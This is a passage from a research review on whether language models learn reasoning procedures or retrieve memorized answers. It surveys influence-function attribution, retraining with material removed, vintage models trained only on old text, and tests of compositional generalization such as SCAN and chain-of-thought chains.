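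The factual questions included the height of the world's tallest mountain and the year the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. Ruis and colleagues chose these tasks because the models got at least 80% of such problems right. When asked for (7 − 4) × 7, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. The influence scores covered these intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, as well as the final answer.

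Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample:

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, they also counted answers whose steps were spread across separate documents, and they found no single document with a complete answer. The larger model's figure for facts may be lower because its questions were more obscure.

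The documents that most influenced reasoning answers often showed how to solve the problem with other numbers. The 100 most influential documents included a formula or program for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1), and another was a multiple-choice question whose answer was the same formula. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected from their share of the corpus, and other code about twice as often. Code was equally overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely.

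A document that supported the answer to one slope question also tended to support the answers to others. For most pairs of factual questions, a document's influence on one answer was unrelated to its influence on the other. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation among slope questions, the researchers wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Most of the correlation disappeared with these controls.

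Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual questions, relative to how much information the answer contained. Ruis and colleagues took this as evidence that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieve stored answers.

Contrary to what Ruis and colleagues expected, the top documents in the larger model accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to remember it, but allow that the difference may be noise. For the reasoning question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated to the question.

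### Do the scores find the right documents?

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. They tested both methods on 5,415 facts and scored each by how high it ranked a passage that states the fact. First place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

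They then trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage. A passage from TrackStar's top ten raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25. This test favours TrackStar, because a gradient-based score estimates something very close to the effect of a single training step. But it does show that the passage stating a fact most clearly isn't necessarily the one that changes the model's answer most.

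Some of the other passages seem to have helped the model guess. It correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, but the first name alone suggests Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one influential passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Recalling facts therefore also involves some inference from related material, so it is not entirely separate from reasoning. Other results were noise. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

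Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* In one of three tests, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, which was enough to make it comply with harmful requests. Three influence methods ranked a harmful example first for at most 7.3% of the resulting answers, while picking at random would have chosen one 8% of the time. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, succeeded 97.7% of the time. With the same model, however, the influence methods matched arithmetic questions to the right type of calculation in 98% to 99% of cases.

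Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and the use of weight changes as a proxy for changes in behaviour. On the last point, they note that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the influence formula also accounts for the direction of the change. They also did not test EK-FAC or pretraining, so their results are only indirectly relevant to the Command R study.

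Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did test EK-FAC in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same made-up value, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When each fact came from one document, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time. When each fact came from 50 documents, only 45% of them appeared in the top 50. BM25 did well throughout. Comparing internal representations, which had worked best in the harmful-data test, did badly, probably because documents about the same fact differed in style and format.

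Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss. Its gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct token. When *p* is 99%, this factor shrinks the token's contribution to a hundredth. The better a model has learned the crucial word in a document, the less that word adds to the document's score, while less relevant words add noise. In one setting, a basic gradient method found only 1% of the right documents. Removing the factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 100%.

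Fine-tuning on invented facts is still very different from pretraining on ordinary text. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore pretrained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a chosen grammatical construction or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made a difference on these items, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

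They gave each method both a correct sentence and a matching incorrect one, and looked for training sentences that favoured the correct version. The table shows the results of the best influence method for each kind of material:

| Removed material | Share of the top ten sentences that contained it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar sentences | 86% |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
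| Words such as "anymore" that depend on a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" and similar sentences | 30% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

On average, the removed sentences scored higher than other training sentences in most of the experiments, so the scores are informative. But a single top-ten list can consist mostly of other sentences. Many of these were still relevant, as when "The boy hurt his knee" supports "The boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences under a simpler version of EK-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Keyword search did better than the best influence method on the sentences with "himself", finding the removed construction every time, but worse on most of the other material.

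These models were far smaller than Command R, and the researchers trained each one only once. Comparing the correct sentence with an incorrect one also makes the task easier. Scores based on the correct sentence alone, the kind the Command R study used, were not enough for "himself" and "anymore".

### Exact influence and its cost

One way to avoid errors from approximation is to calculate influence exactly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one long calculation that starts with the weight of each document and ends with the final output. It works backwards through every update and adds up each document's effects. It also fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so the result applies to one specific model.

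To test the method, they repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model during fine-tuning. On the language model, EK-FAC and another common method predicted the losses no better than guessing. Even exact influence became less accurate as they removed more data, because it still extends a straight line from the original model, as in the example with 2, 4 and 9.

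EK-FAC's top-ranked documents may still be relevant despite its failure here. Removing a random 1% of the data combines many small effects, and predicting their sum for one particular model is a different task from finding the few documents with the largest effects.

For each query, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. Repeating the Command R study's 80 questions for one model would take as much computation as 240 to 400 pretraining runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by sending a weighted mixture of queries through each backward pass and estimating the individual scores from several mixtures. They have tried this on a language model with 92 million parameters, so exact attribution of a large model's pretraining is not yet feasible.

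Even exact calculations would not settle every disagreement about influence. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough to calculate the effects precisely. The ranking of training examples changed depending on whether they removed an example or increased its weight, and whether they measured the classifier's loss or its raw score for the right label. A document's influence on an output is therefore defined only for a specific change to the training data and a specific measurement.

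### Which conclusions about reasoning hold up

The Command R scores measured the probability of an entire written solution, including stock phrases such as "First, let's evaluate the expression", not whether the solution was correct. A document could therefore score highly on many slope questions by teaching the model the usual layout of an answer, much as TrackStar's uncorrected rankings favoured passages that resembled the question template. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting explains some of the correlation, but their control questions make it unlikely to explain most of it. The formulas and programs near the top of the rankings are also what someone would need to calculate a slope. The best-supported conclusion Ruis and colleagues draw is that documents showing a procedure help the model use it on other numbers.

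Some evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that influence scores can identify useful kinds of reasoning data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC to score the training examples of a 7-billion-parameter model. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and programming, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. When the researchers changed the mix of data accordingly, accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain is about three more correct answers.

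The absence of answers from the top documents is less convincing as evidence against retrieval. Ruis and colleagues considered whether the models retrieve answers from rare documents that their sample missed, but replied that many answers were in the sample and ranked low. This is largely true of arithmetic, where they found individual steps outside the top 500 for 13 of 20 questions, although they found a complete answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found just three steps in total, so the sample may not contain those answers, and its ranking can't show that the models didn't use them.

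The factor of 1 − *p* raises a further doubt about arithmetic. A model trained on thousands of copies of 3 × 7 = 21 will predict "21" with near certainty, so documents containing that line will get very low scores for it. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the overall size of the document's gradient, but this does not correct for individual tokens. A memorized multiplication table might therefore barely show up in their rankings. This would fit the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a memorized table of one-digit sums inside a longer calculation.

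The claim that models rely less on each document when they reason than when they recall facts depends on the sizes of the influence scores, not just their order. Ilyas and Engstrom found that EK-FAC's predictions were not even of the right order of magnitude in their tests. The difference may be real, but these scores are too unreliable to show how large it is.

The evidence also supports only a narrow conclusion. Documents about slopes helped with other slope questions, but influence scores for different kinds of reasoning were mostly uncorrelated. Applying a known formula to new numbers, like adding two eight-digit numbers that never appear together in the corpus, goes beyond copying an answer but does not require a procedure that would also work on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

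## Removing material from training and testing what the model still learns

The most direct way to find out whether a model copied an ability from particular examples is to delete those examples, train a new model on the rest of the corpus, and test it. If the new model still has the ability, it must have learned it from other material. Retraining avoids the approximations behind influence scores, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly use small models. Finding all the examples to delete is also difficult.

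Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same comparison to define a measure of memorization in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*:

counterfactual memorization of a text = average score on the text of models trained with it − average score on the text of models trained without it

The score is the share of the text's tokens that a model predicts correctly. Suppose models trained on a news report predict 80% of its tokens and models that never saw it predict 35%. The report's counterfactual memorization is 45 percentage points, and the other 35 points come from general knowledge of English and of the news. Zhang and colleagues trained many models on different random parts of a corpus. Each text was in the training data of some models but not others, so they could measure all the texts with one set of models.

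A software licence that appears thousands of times in the training data would score close to zero on this measure, because a model trained without one copy is still trained on the others. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model composed the text itself.

### Grammar without examples

"A beautiful five days" is correct English, although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "a five days" is wrong. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed all phrases like this from a corpus of at most 100 million words and trained transformers on the rest. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the models still generalized to the missing construction because the corpus contained related ones. "A few days", for instance, also puts "a" before a plural noun. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed other grammatical patterns from 83 million words of Wikipedia and likewise concluded that models can learn from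 indirect evidence.

Oba and colleagues (2024) got a negative result with a different method. They inserted invented words into the training text and tested whether models learned how to use them. If the invented word is "wug", a direct example would be "wug loves herself", and an indirect one would be "wug helping the child loves herself", where other words separate "wug" from "herself". The models learned from the direct examples but not from the indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues think this casts doubt on the earlier studies, whose models may have scored somewhat above chance because of word combinations that the filters missed. Both results could also be right, since learning the properties of one new word is a different task from extending a pattern to familiar words.

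Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining experiments, which they also used to check influence scores, involved far more text. Each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect sentence, so guessing would score 50%. With the two largest training sets, removing a pattern lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. On words such as "anymore", which need a negative, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. On questions such as "Which girls ran?", it fell from 59% to 45%, but even the model trained on the full data had barely learned this pattern. The exception was sentences like "There are few cars", which are easy to learn and which the filter may not have removed completely.

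The researchers deliberately chose patterns that seemed to depend on specific examples, so this result is weaker evidence against abstraction than it looks. "Anymore" nearly always appears with a negative, so deleting its correct uses removes most of what a model could learn about the word. By contrast, deleting "a beautiful five days" leaves its common words and similar phrases in the corpus. The models in these studies could extend a pattern to a closely related one, which is a modest kind of abstraction, but they needed related patterns in the training data to do so.

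### Facts without the sentences that state them

Facts should be harder to recover than grammar, because few of them follow from a rule. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by removing sentences that contained both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

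The small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The original model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the retrained model lost 261 of them, or about two in five. But it also got about 160 facts right that the original model had got wrong. Some of these gains came from the multiple-choice format. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to choose Warsaw over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

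Three in five of the learned facts still survived the removal. The filter may have missed some spellings of the names. A model can also guess from related facts, or favour an answer that is common for that type of question.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tried to rule out such guesses. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and continued its pretraining on 60 billion tokens of Persian text with 500 facts removed. If the model could then state one of these facts in Persian, it would have had to carry it over from English.

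Removing every sentence that contained both names took out 0.61% of the Persian tokens but left enough clues for the model to learn some of the facts. The researchers therefore also trained a version on data without any sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact, such as Einstein. As a control, they trained another version on data with a similar amount of unrelated text removed.

They also made the wrong answers harder to dismiss. If the alternatives for an Iranian writer's birthplace are random cities from around the world, a model can pick the right one from the writer's name alone, so in the harder version all the alternatives were major Iranian cities. With these alternatives and the strictest removal, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. On facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, its accuracy was close to chance. At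 this size, a model's knowledge of a fact seems to depend heavily on the language it learned the fact in. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that a sentence's influence depends on the order of its words.

Repeating only part of a model's training takes less compute than retraining it from the start. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, change the documents it would have been trained on next, and repeat that stretch of training. To test factual knowledge, they changed documents that mention both names in a fact. The model then learned fewer of the facts, but the changes did not always prevent learning. Documents found with standard retrieval tools did not fully explain the model's knowledge either. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from text the model was trained on before the copy was saved, so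 this result is weaker evidence of inference than the same result after full retraining would be.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a more radical method, which replaces the names of people, places and events throughout the corpus with placeholders and trains a model from scratch. Names in users' questions are also replaced, and a program puts them back into the answer. The aim is to train a model that learns language but few facts about named things, so it has to rely on documents in the prompt.

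### Learning Python from books printed before 1931

A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. This removes much more material, and everything invented since then should be new to the model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation.

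The researchers gave both kinds of model a test of short programming problems in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt included several Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

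The best of these answers decoded a simple cipher. The prompt gave a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that reverses it. It copied the encoding function and changed one character, from a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, and no book in the corpus could have supplied the Python code. But the prompt supplied all of it except the minus sign, and a one-character change could turn up by luck in 100 attempts. The idea of reversing a cipher is also much older than 1931. The answer is a good example of recombination because it expresses an old idea in a notation the model had just been shown.

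In more general tests, talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. About half of the knowledge gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that much of the rest comes from the choice of subjects in old books and from errors in scanned text. In a separate experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

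Later fine-tuning on code nearly closed the gap between the twins on a harder programming test. *talkie-1930-coder*, by the developer ricdomolm, describes training talkie on 100,000 records of software repairs and testing it on 446 real repair tasks. Talkie solved 4.5% of them, or about 20, and the modern twin solved 5.8%, or about 26, after the same fine-tuning. This suggests that old books prepare a model to learn programming almost as well as web text does, although both scores are so low that the test may not have been able to show a larger difference. The result isn't evidence that a model can work out programming from old books alone, because the fine-tuning supplied many examples.

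### Leaks from the future

A cutoff only works if nothing later gets into the corpus. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed New Deal laws. It had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but filtering can miss misdated documents, modern introductions and later footnotes. A modern AI system used to read the scans also sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

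Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses, catalogue numbers and notes by later editors from the text. They also avoided training the model on a modern assistant's answers. The example answers they used instead could contain only words from a source document written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

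Both teams checked their cutoffs by measuring how well the models predicted descriptions of dated historical events. Predictions got worse for events after the cutoff, as expected. Luo and colleagues found little change across the years for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. But this check is too coarse to rule out leaks, since Talkie passed it even though it had learned about the United Nations.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives a clearer example. Liu wanted to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840, but many of the digital copies had no dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given a list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, the resulting model continued with the next name, which came into use in 1851.

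Liu then dated the books again and trained a new model. Relative to a modern model, it needed 38% more bits per character to encode accounts of events after 1840 than accounts of earlier events. However, the faulty first version had also shown a rise, of about 9%. A search of the cleaned corpus still found at least four whole books that appeared to be from after 1840, and none of Liu's tests on the model revealed this contamination. The four books made up only 0.05% of the corpus, but their roughly 640,000 characters are more than enough to explain a scientific theory.

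### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover scientific breakthroughs. If a model passed without leaks or hints, it would be hard to argue that it could only rearrange what people had already written.

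The bending of starlight by the Sun would make a good test question. In 1911, Einstein predicted that light passing close to the Sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. His full theory of 1915 gave about twice as much. A model that only combined published results would probably arrive at the smaller figure, so a correct derivation of the larger one would suggest that it had gone beyond them. Explaining the slow turning of Mercury's orbit would be less convincing, because astronomers had measured it long before 1911 and a model could adjust its equations to fit.

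A modern model can't take this test, even with all the names removed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick out the reinterpretation from two rival scientific accounts, such as relativistic mass and Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right in 87% of trials with the real names but only 48% with other names, and guessing would score 50%. The exception was the relativity case, which the model got right every time even without the names, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognizable by itself.

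Michael Hla tried something close to Hassabis's test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at relativity and quantum physics. When given the results of landmark experiments, it sometimes stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy, a central idea of quantum physics. Hla considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning, and test results from Luo and colleagues support this. The table shows accuracy on two sets of school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

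| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions, so its failure to derive relativity is almost no evidence about what larger models could do. Some of these questions may require knowledge from after 1900, but a model that does poorly on school science is unlikely to derive relativity.

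The corpora also lack much of the work Einstein started from. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of library books, and most of the corpus dates from between 1800 and 1900. All of it is in English, while Einstein published in German. The model could therefore fail because it was not trained on the relevant physics, rather than because it could not go beyond that physics.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level vintage model in the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In October 2026, talkie was still the largest of the English vintage models Liu listed. All of them are far smaller than the frontier models that have recently made mathematical discoveries.

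An apparent success would need just as much scrutiny. A 10,000-token article on general relativity would be about one five-millionth of TypewriterLM's corpus, and a filter could easily miss it. A model would probably need to see the theory more than once to learn it, but talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt shows that enough text can get past a filter for a model to learn from it.

The prompt can also reveal the answer. Someone who knows the theory will include the experiments that turned out to matter and leave out the hundreds that didn't, but selecting those experiments is a large part of the discovery. Asking whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing gives the model Einstein's starting point. If the experimenter then picks the most promising of many answers, that choice also relies on modern knowledge. The Python test avoided this last problem because a program could check each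 attempt.

Further training can have the same effect as a leading prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded talkie's answers while talkie was being trained as an assistant, and talkie's later practice conversations were with Claude Opus 4.6. Both Claude models were trained on text that includes modern physics. The grading was meant to make talkie better at following instructions, but Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes its behaviour more modern. An earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after this training.

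Researchers could check a prompt for hints by giving it to another model whose training text ends several decades earlier. If a model trained only on text up to 1860 also stated that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, the idea probably came from the prompt.

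## Combining known parts in ways not seen in training

Tests of compositional generalization keep all the parts in the training data and hold back only some combinations of them, whereas the retraining experiments removed whole facts, grammatical patterns or decades. A model that handles the missing combinations can't have copied them.

### "Jump twice"

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the requirement formally. Let P be the set of parts, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations, where each combination consists of some parts and the rule that joins them. Then

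P(test) ⊆ P(training), R(test) ⊆ R(training), C(test) ∩ C(training) = ∅

In words, every part and every rule in the test also occurs in training, but none of the tested combinations does.

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN is a miniature language of 13 words with 20,910 possible commands, and a model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

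| Command | Correct actions | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | Yes |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | Yes |
| run twice | RUN RUN | Yes |
| jump | JUMP | Yes |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | No |

The verbs are parts, and "twice" is a rule that turns any action X into X X. A model that has learned this rule needs only the meaning of "jump" to get the last line right. A model that has stored the translation of each phrase, or that relies on overall resemblance to familiar commands, may fail because "jump" never appeared next to another word in training.

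### A challenge from 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rule. They claimed that neural networks lack this capacity and so can't be good models of the mind. Critics replied that people may be less rule-like than the argument assumes, and that networks with better designs may be more so, as Lake and Baroni recount in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023).

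SCAN tested the argument experimentally. In 2017, Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard design for translation before transformers, on a random 80% of the SCAN commands. The best network translated 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. Another got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But a random split leaves commands very similar to every test command in the training set. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but each half of it appeared in 83 training commands.

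The networks did much worse when training and test commands differed systematically. After training on all commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the longer ones right. Its score rose to 60.2% when it was given the correct number of actions, so part of the problem was stopping at the right point. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that networks that had scored 100% on a random split scored 12.5% on verbs like "jump" that had appeared only alone in training.

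*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the SCAN task, so that a model had to recover the command from the actions. It found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version, so a good SCAN score is weak evidence of a general ability to combine known parts.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni answered the challenge by changing the training. They gave a small transformer many miniature languages, each with its own words and rules. For each language, the network received a few example instructions with their meanings, then had to carry out new instructions built from the same words. Memorizing word meanings didn't help, because they changed from one language to the next.

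They compared the network with 25 people who learned an invented language from 14 examples. People followed its rules exactly in 80.7% of their answers to new instructions, and the network did so in 82.4%. The researchers had deliberately mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them, which makes the close match less impressive. The network's best version got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer, which is better evidence of what it had learned.

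The same approach brought errors below 1% on the parts of SCAN that test new words. It did equally well on the corresponding parts of COGS, where a model translates English sentences into logical formulas and must, for example, handle a noun it has seen in only one sentence. But Lake and Baroni report error rates of 100% on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Their results refute the claim that standard networks can't be systematic at all, but don't show whether ordinary pretraining makes them systematic.

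### The dispute over large models

In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of worked solutions from training. A model that has seen many long multiplications can reproduce "7 × 8 is 56, carry the 5" wherever it fits. A problem with more steps requires more fragments and more joins between them, so the model is more likely to reach a part it can't match. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dziri's team drew each solution as a graph of calculations and showed that performance can fall as the graphs become more complex.

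*Skill-Mix*, by Dingli Yu and colleagues, supported the opposite conclusion in the same year. It asks a model to write a text that shows several chosen skills at once, such as using a metaphor and making a particular kind of argument. The paper argues that there are too many combinations for the corpus to contain them all. For example, there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 skills out of 100, and 100 possible topics bring the total to 7.5 billion assignments. OLMo's corpus has 3.2 billion documents. If each document matched one assignment, more than half of the assignments would have no match, and a model that succeeded on most randomly chosen ones would have to succeed on some it had never seen. The weak point is that a long document may show many skills, and one that shows 10 of the 100 covers 252 sets of 5.

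These two results are compatible because the tasks have different requirements. A paragraph can still be good with a clumsy metaphor in it, but a wrong digit early in a multiplication usually makes everything after it wrong. *Skill-Mix* is evidence that models can combine a few familiar skills in new ways, while Dziri and colleagues tested whether models can carry exact results through many dependent steps.

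Large models still do poorly on SCAN commands longer than those in training. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to translate commands directly into actions. On the longer commands, Llama scored 11.9% and Qwen 18.4%, no better than the best recurrent network of 2017. Both models got about 81% to 82% right on COGS. Further training that rewarded correct outputs raised the best scores on the longer commands only to 23.4% for Llama and 22.7% for Qwen.

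Good scores on published tests are harder to interpret for pretrained models because a combination missing from the fine-tuning data may still have been in the pretraining corpus, as Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. Researchers have therefore used invented operations and facts, or compared copies of one model that differ only in later training.

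### Writing out the steps

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026), Liang, Yuan and Zhou fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B on five operations on short strings of Greek letters: reversing the string, rotating it, substituting letters, duplicating letters and removing duplicates. Some copies saw only single operations, some saw sequences of three, and some saw a mixture of sequences of three and five. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps. Half of the copies learned to write out each intermediate result (a chain of thought), and the rest learned to give only the final string. All were then tested on sequences of up to nine operations.

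| Training data | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single steps | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Chains of 3 | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of 3 | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

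Five operations can form nearly 2 million different nine-step chains. None of these chains was in the fine-tuning data, but a model trained on short chains could still solve most of them when it wrote out its steps.

Liang and colleagues also repeated the "jump twice" test by training the model on one operation only by itself, never in a longer chain. When that operation was reversal, accuracy on nine-step problems was 87.1% with written steps and 5.5% without. For the other operations, accuracy with written steps ranged from 66.7% to 80.1%.

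Their mathematical explanation is that writing out the steps turns one unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. In simplified form, if εᵢ is the chance of an error at step *i* when all the earlier steps are right, then

chance that a chain of T steps goes wrong ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

because a chain can only go wrong if some step is the first to fail. With a 1% chance of error at each step, nine steps fail at most 9% of the time. The theorem that Liang and colleagues prove has this form for the model's prediction loss, with a multiplier that depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps.

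However, each εᵢ refers to the situations that arise in the long problem, which may differ from those in training. The table suggests that they did. A model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems, which implies 97.2% accuracy per step. At that rate it would solve 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 22%, so the individual steps must have become less reliable in longer problems. One likely reason is that a nine-step problem starts with a much longer list of operations than any in this model's training data.

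A step the model writes helps most when it contains everything the next step needs. In the standard format, each step restated the current string and the remaining operations. When the steps left this information out, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6% in the tests with a held-out operation.

### Combining facts without writing

A model that answers immediately has to do all of this inside its network. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but problems with more unwritten steps are harder. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested a transformer that can run the same layers repeatedly before answering questions about chains of family relations. The model trained on chains of two to five relations. Its accuracy fell as chains grew, but it still got at least 66% correct on chains of six and seven, which is above chance. Running the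 layers more times than in training made no difference. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) identifies training conditions under which a small GPT-2-like model can combine facts outside the usual training pattern. That study used artificial data and only two steps, so it can't show how far the method extends.

Recall without written reasoning can fail even with a single fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, including one that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that a model given the description first was no more likely to produce her name than a random name.

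Swapping the two ends of a true sentence can make it false, as when "a violin is an instrument" becomes "an instrument is a violin." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test with a relation R and its proper inverse R⁻¹, such as "A directed B" and "B was directed by A." The celebrity experiment meets this condition because each description fitted only one person.

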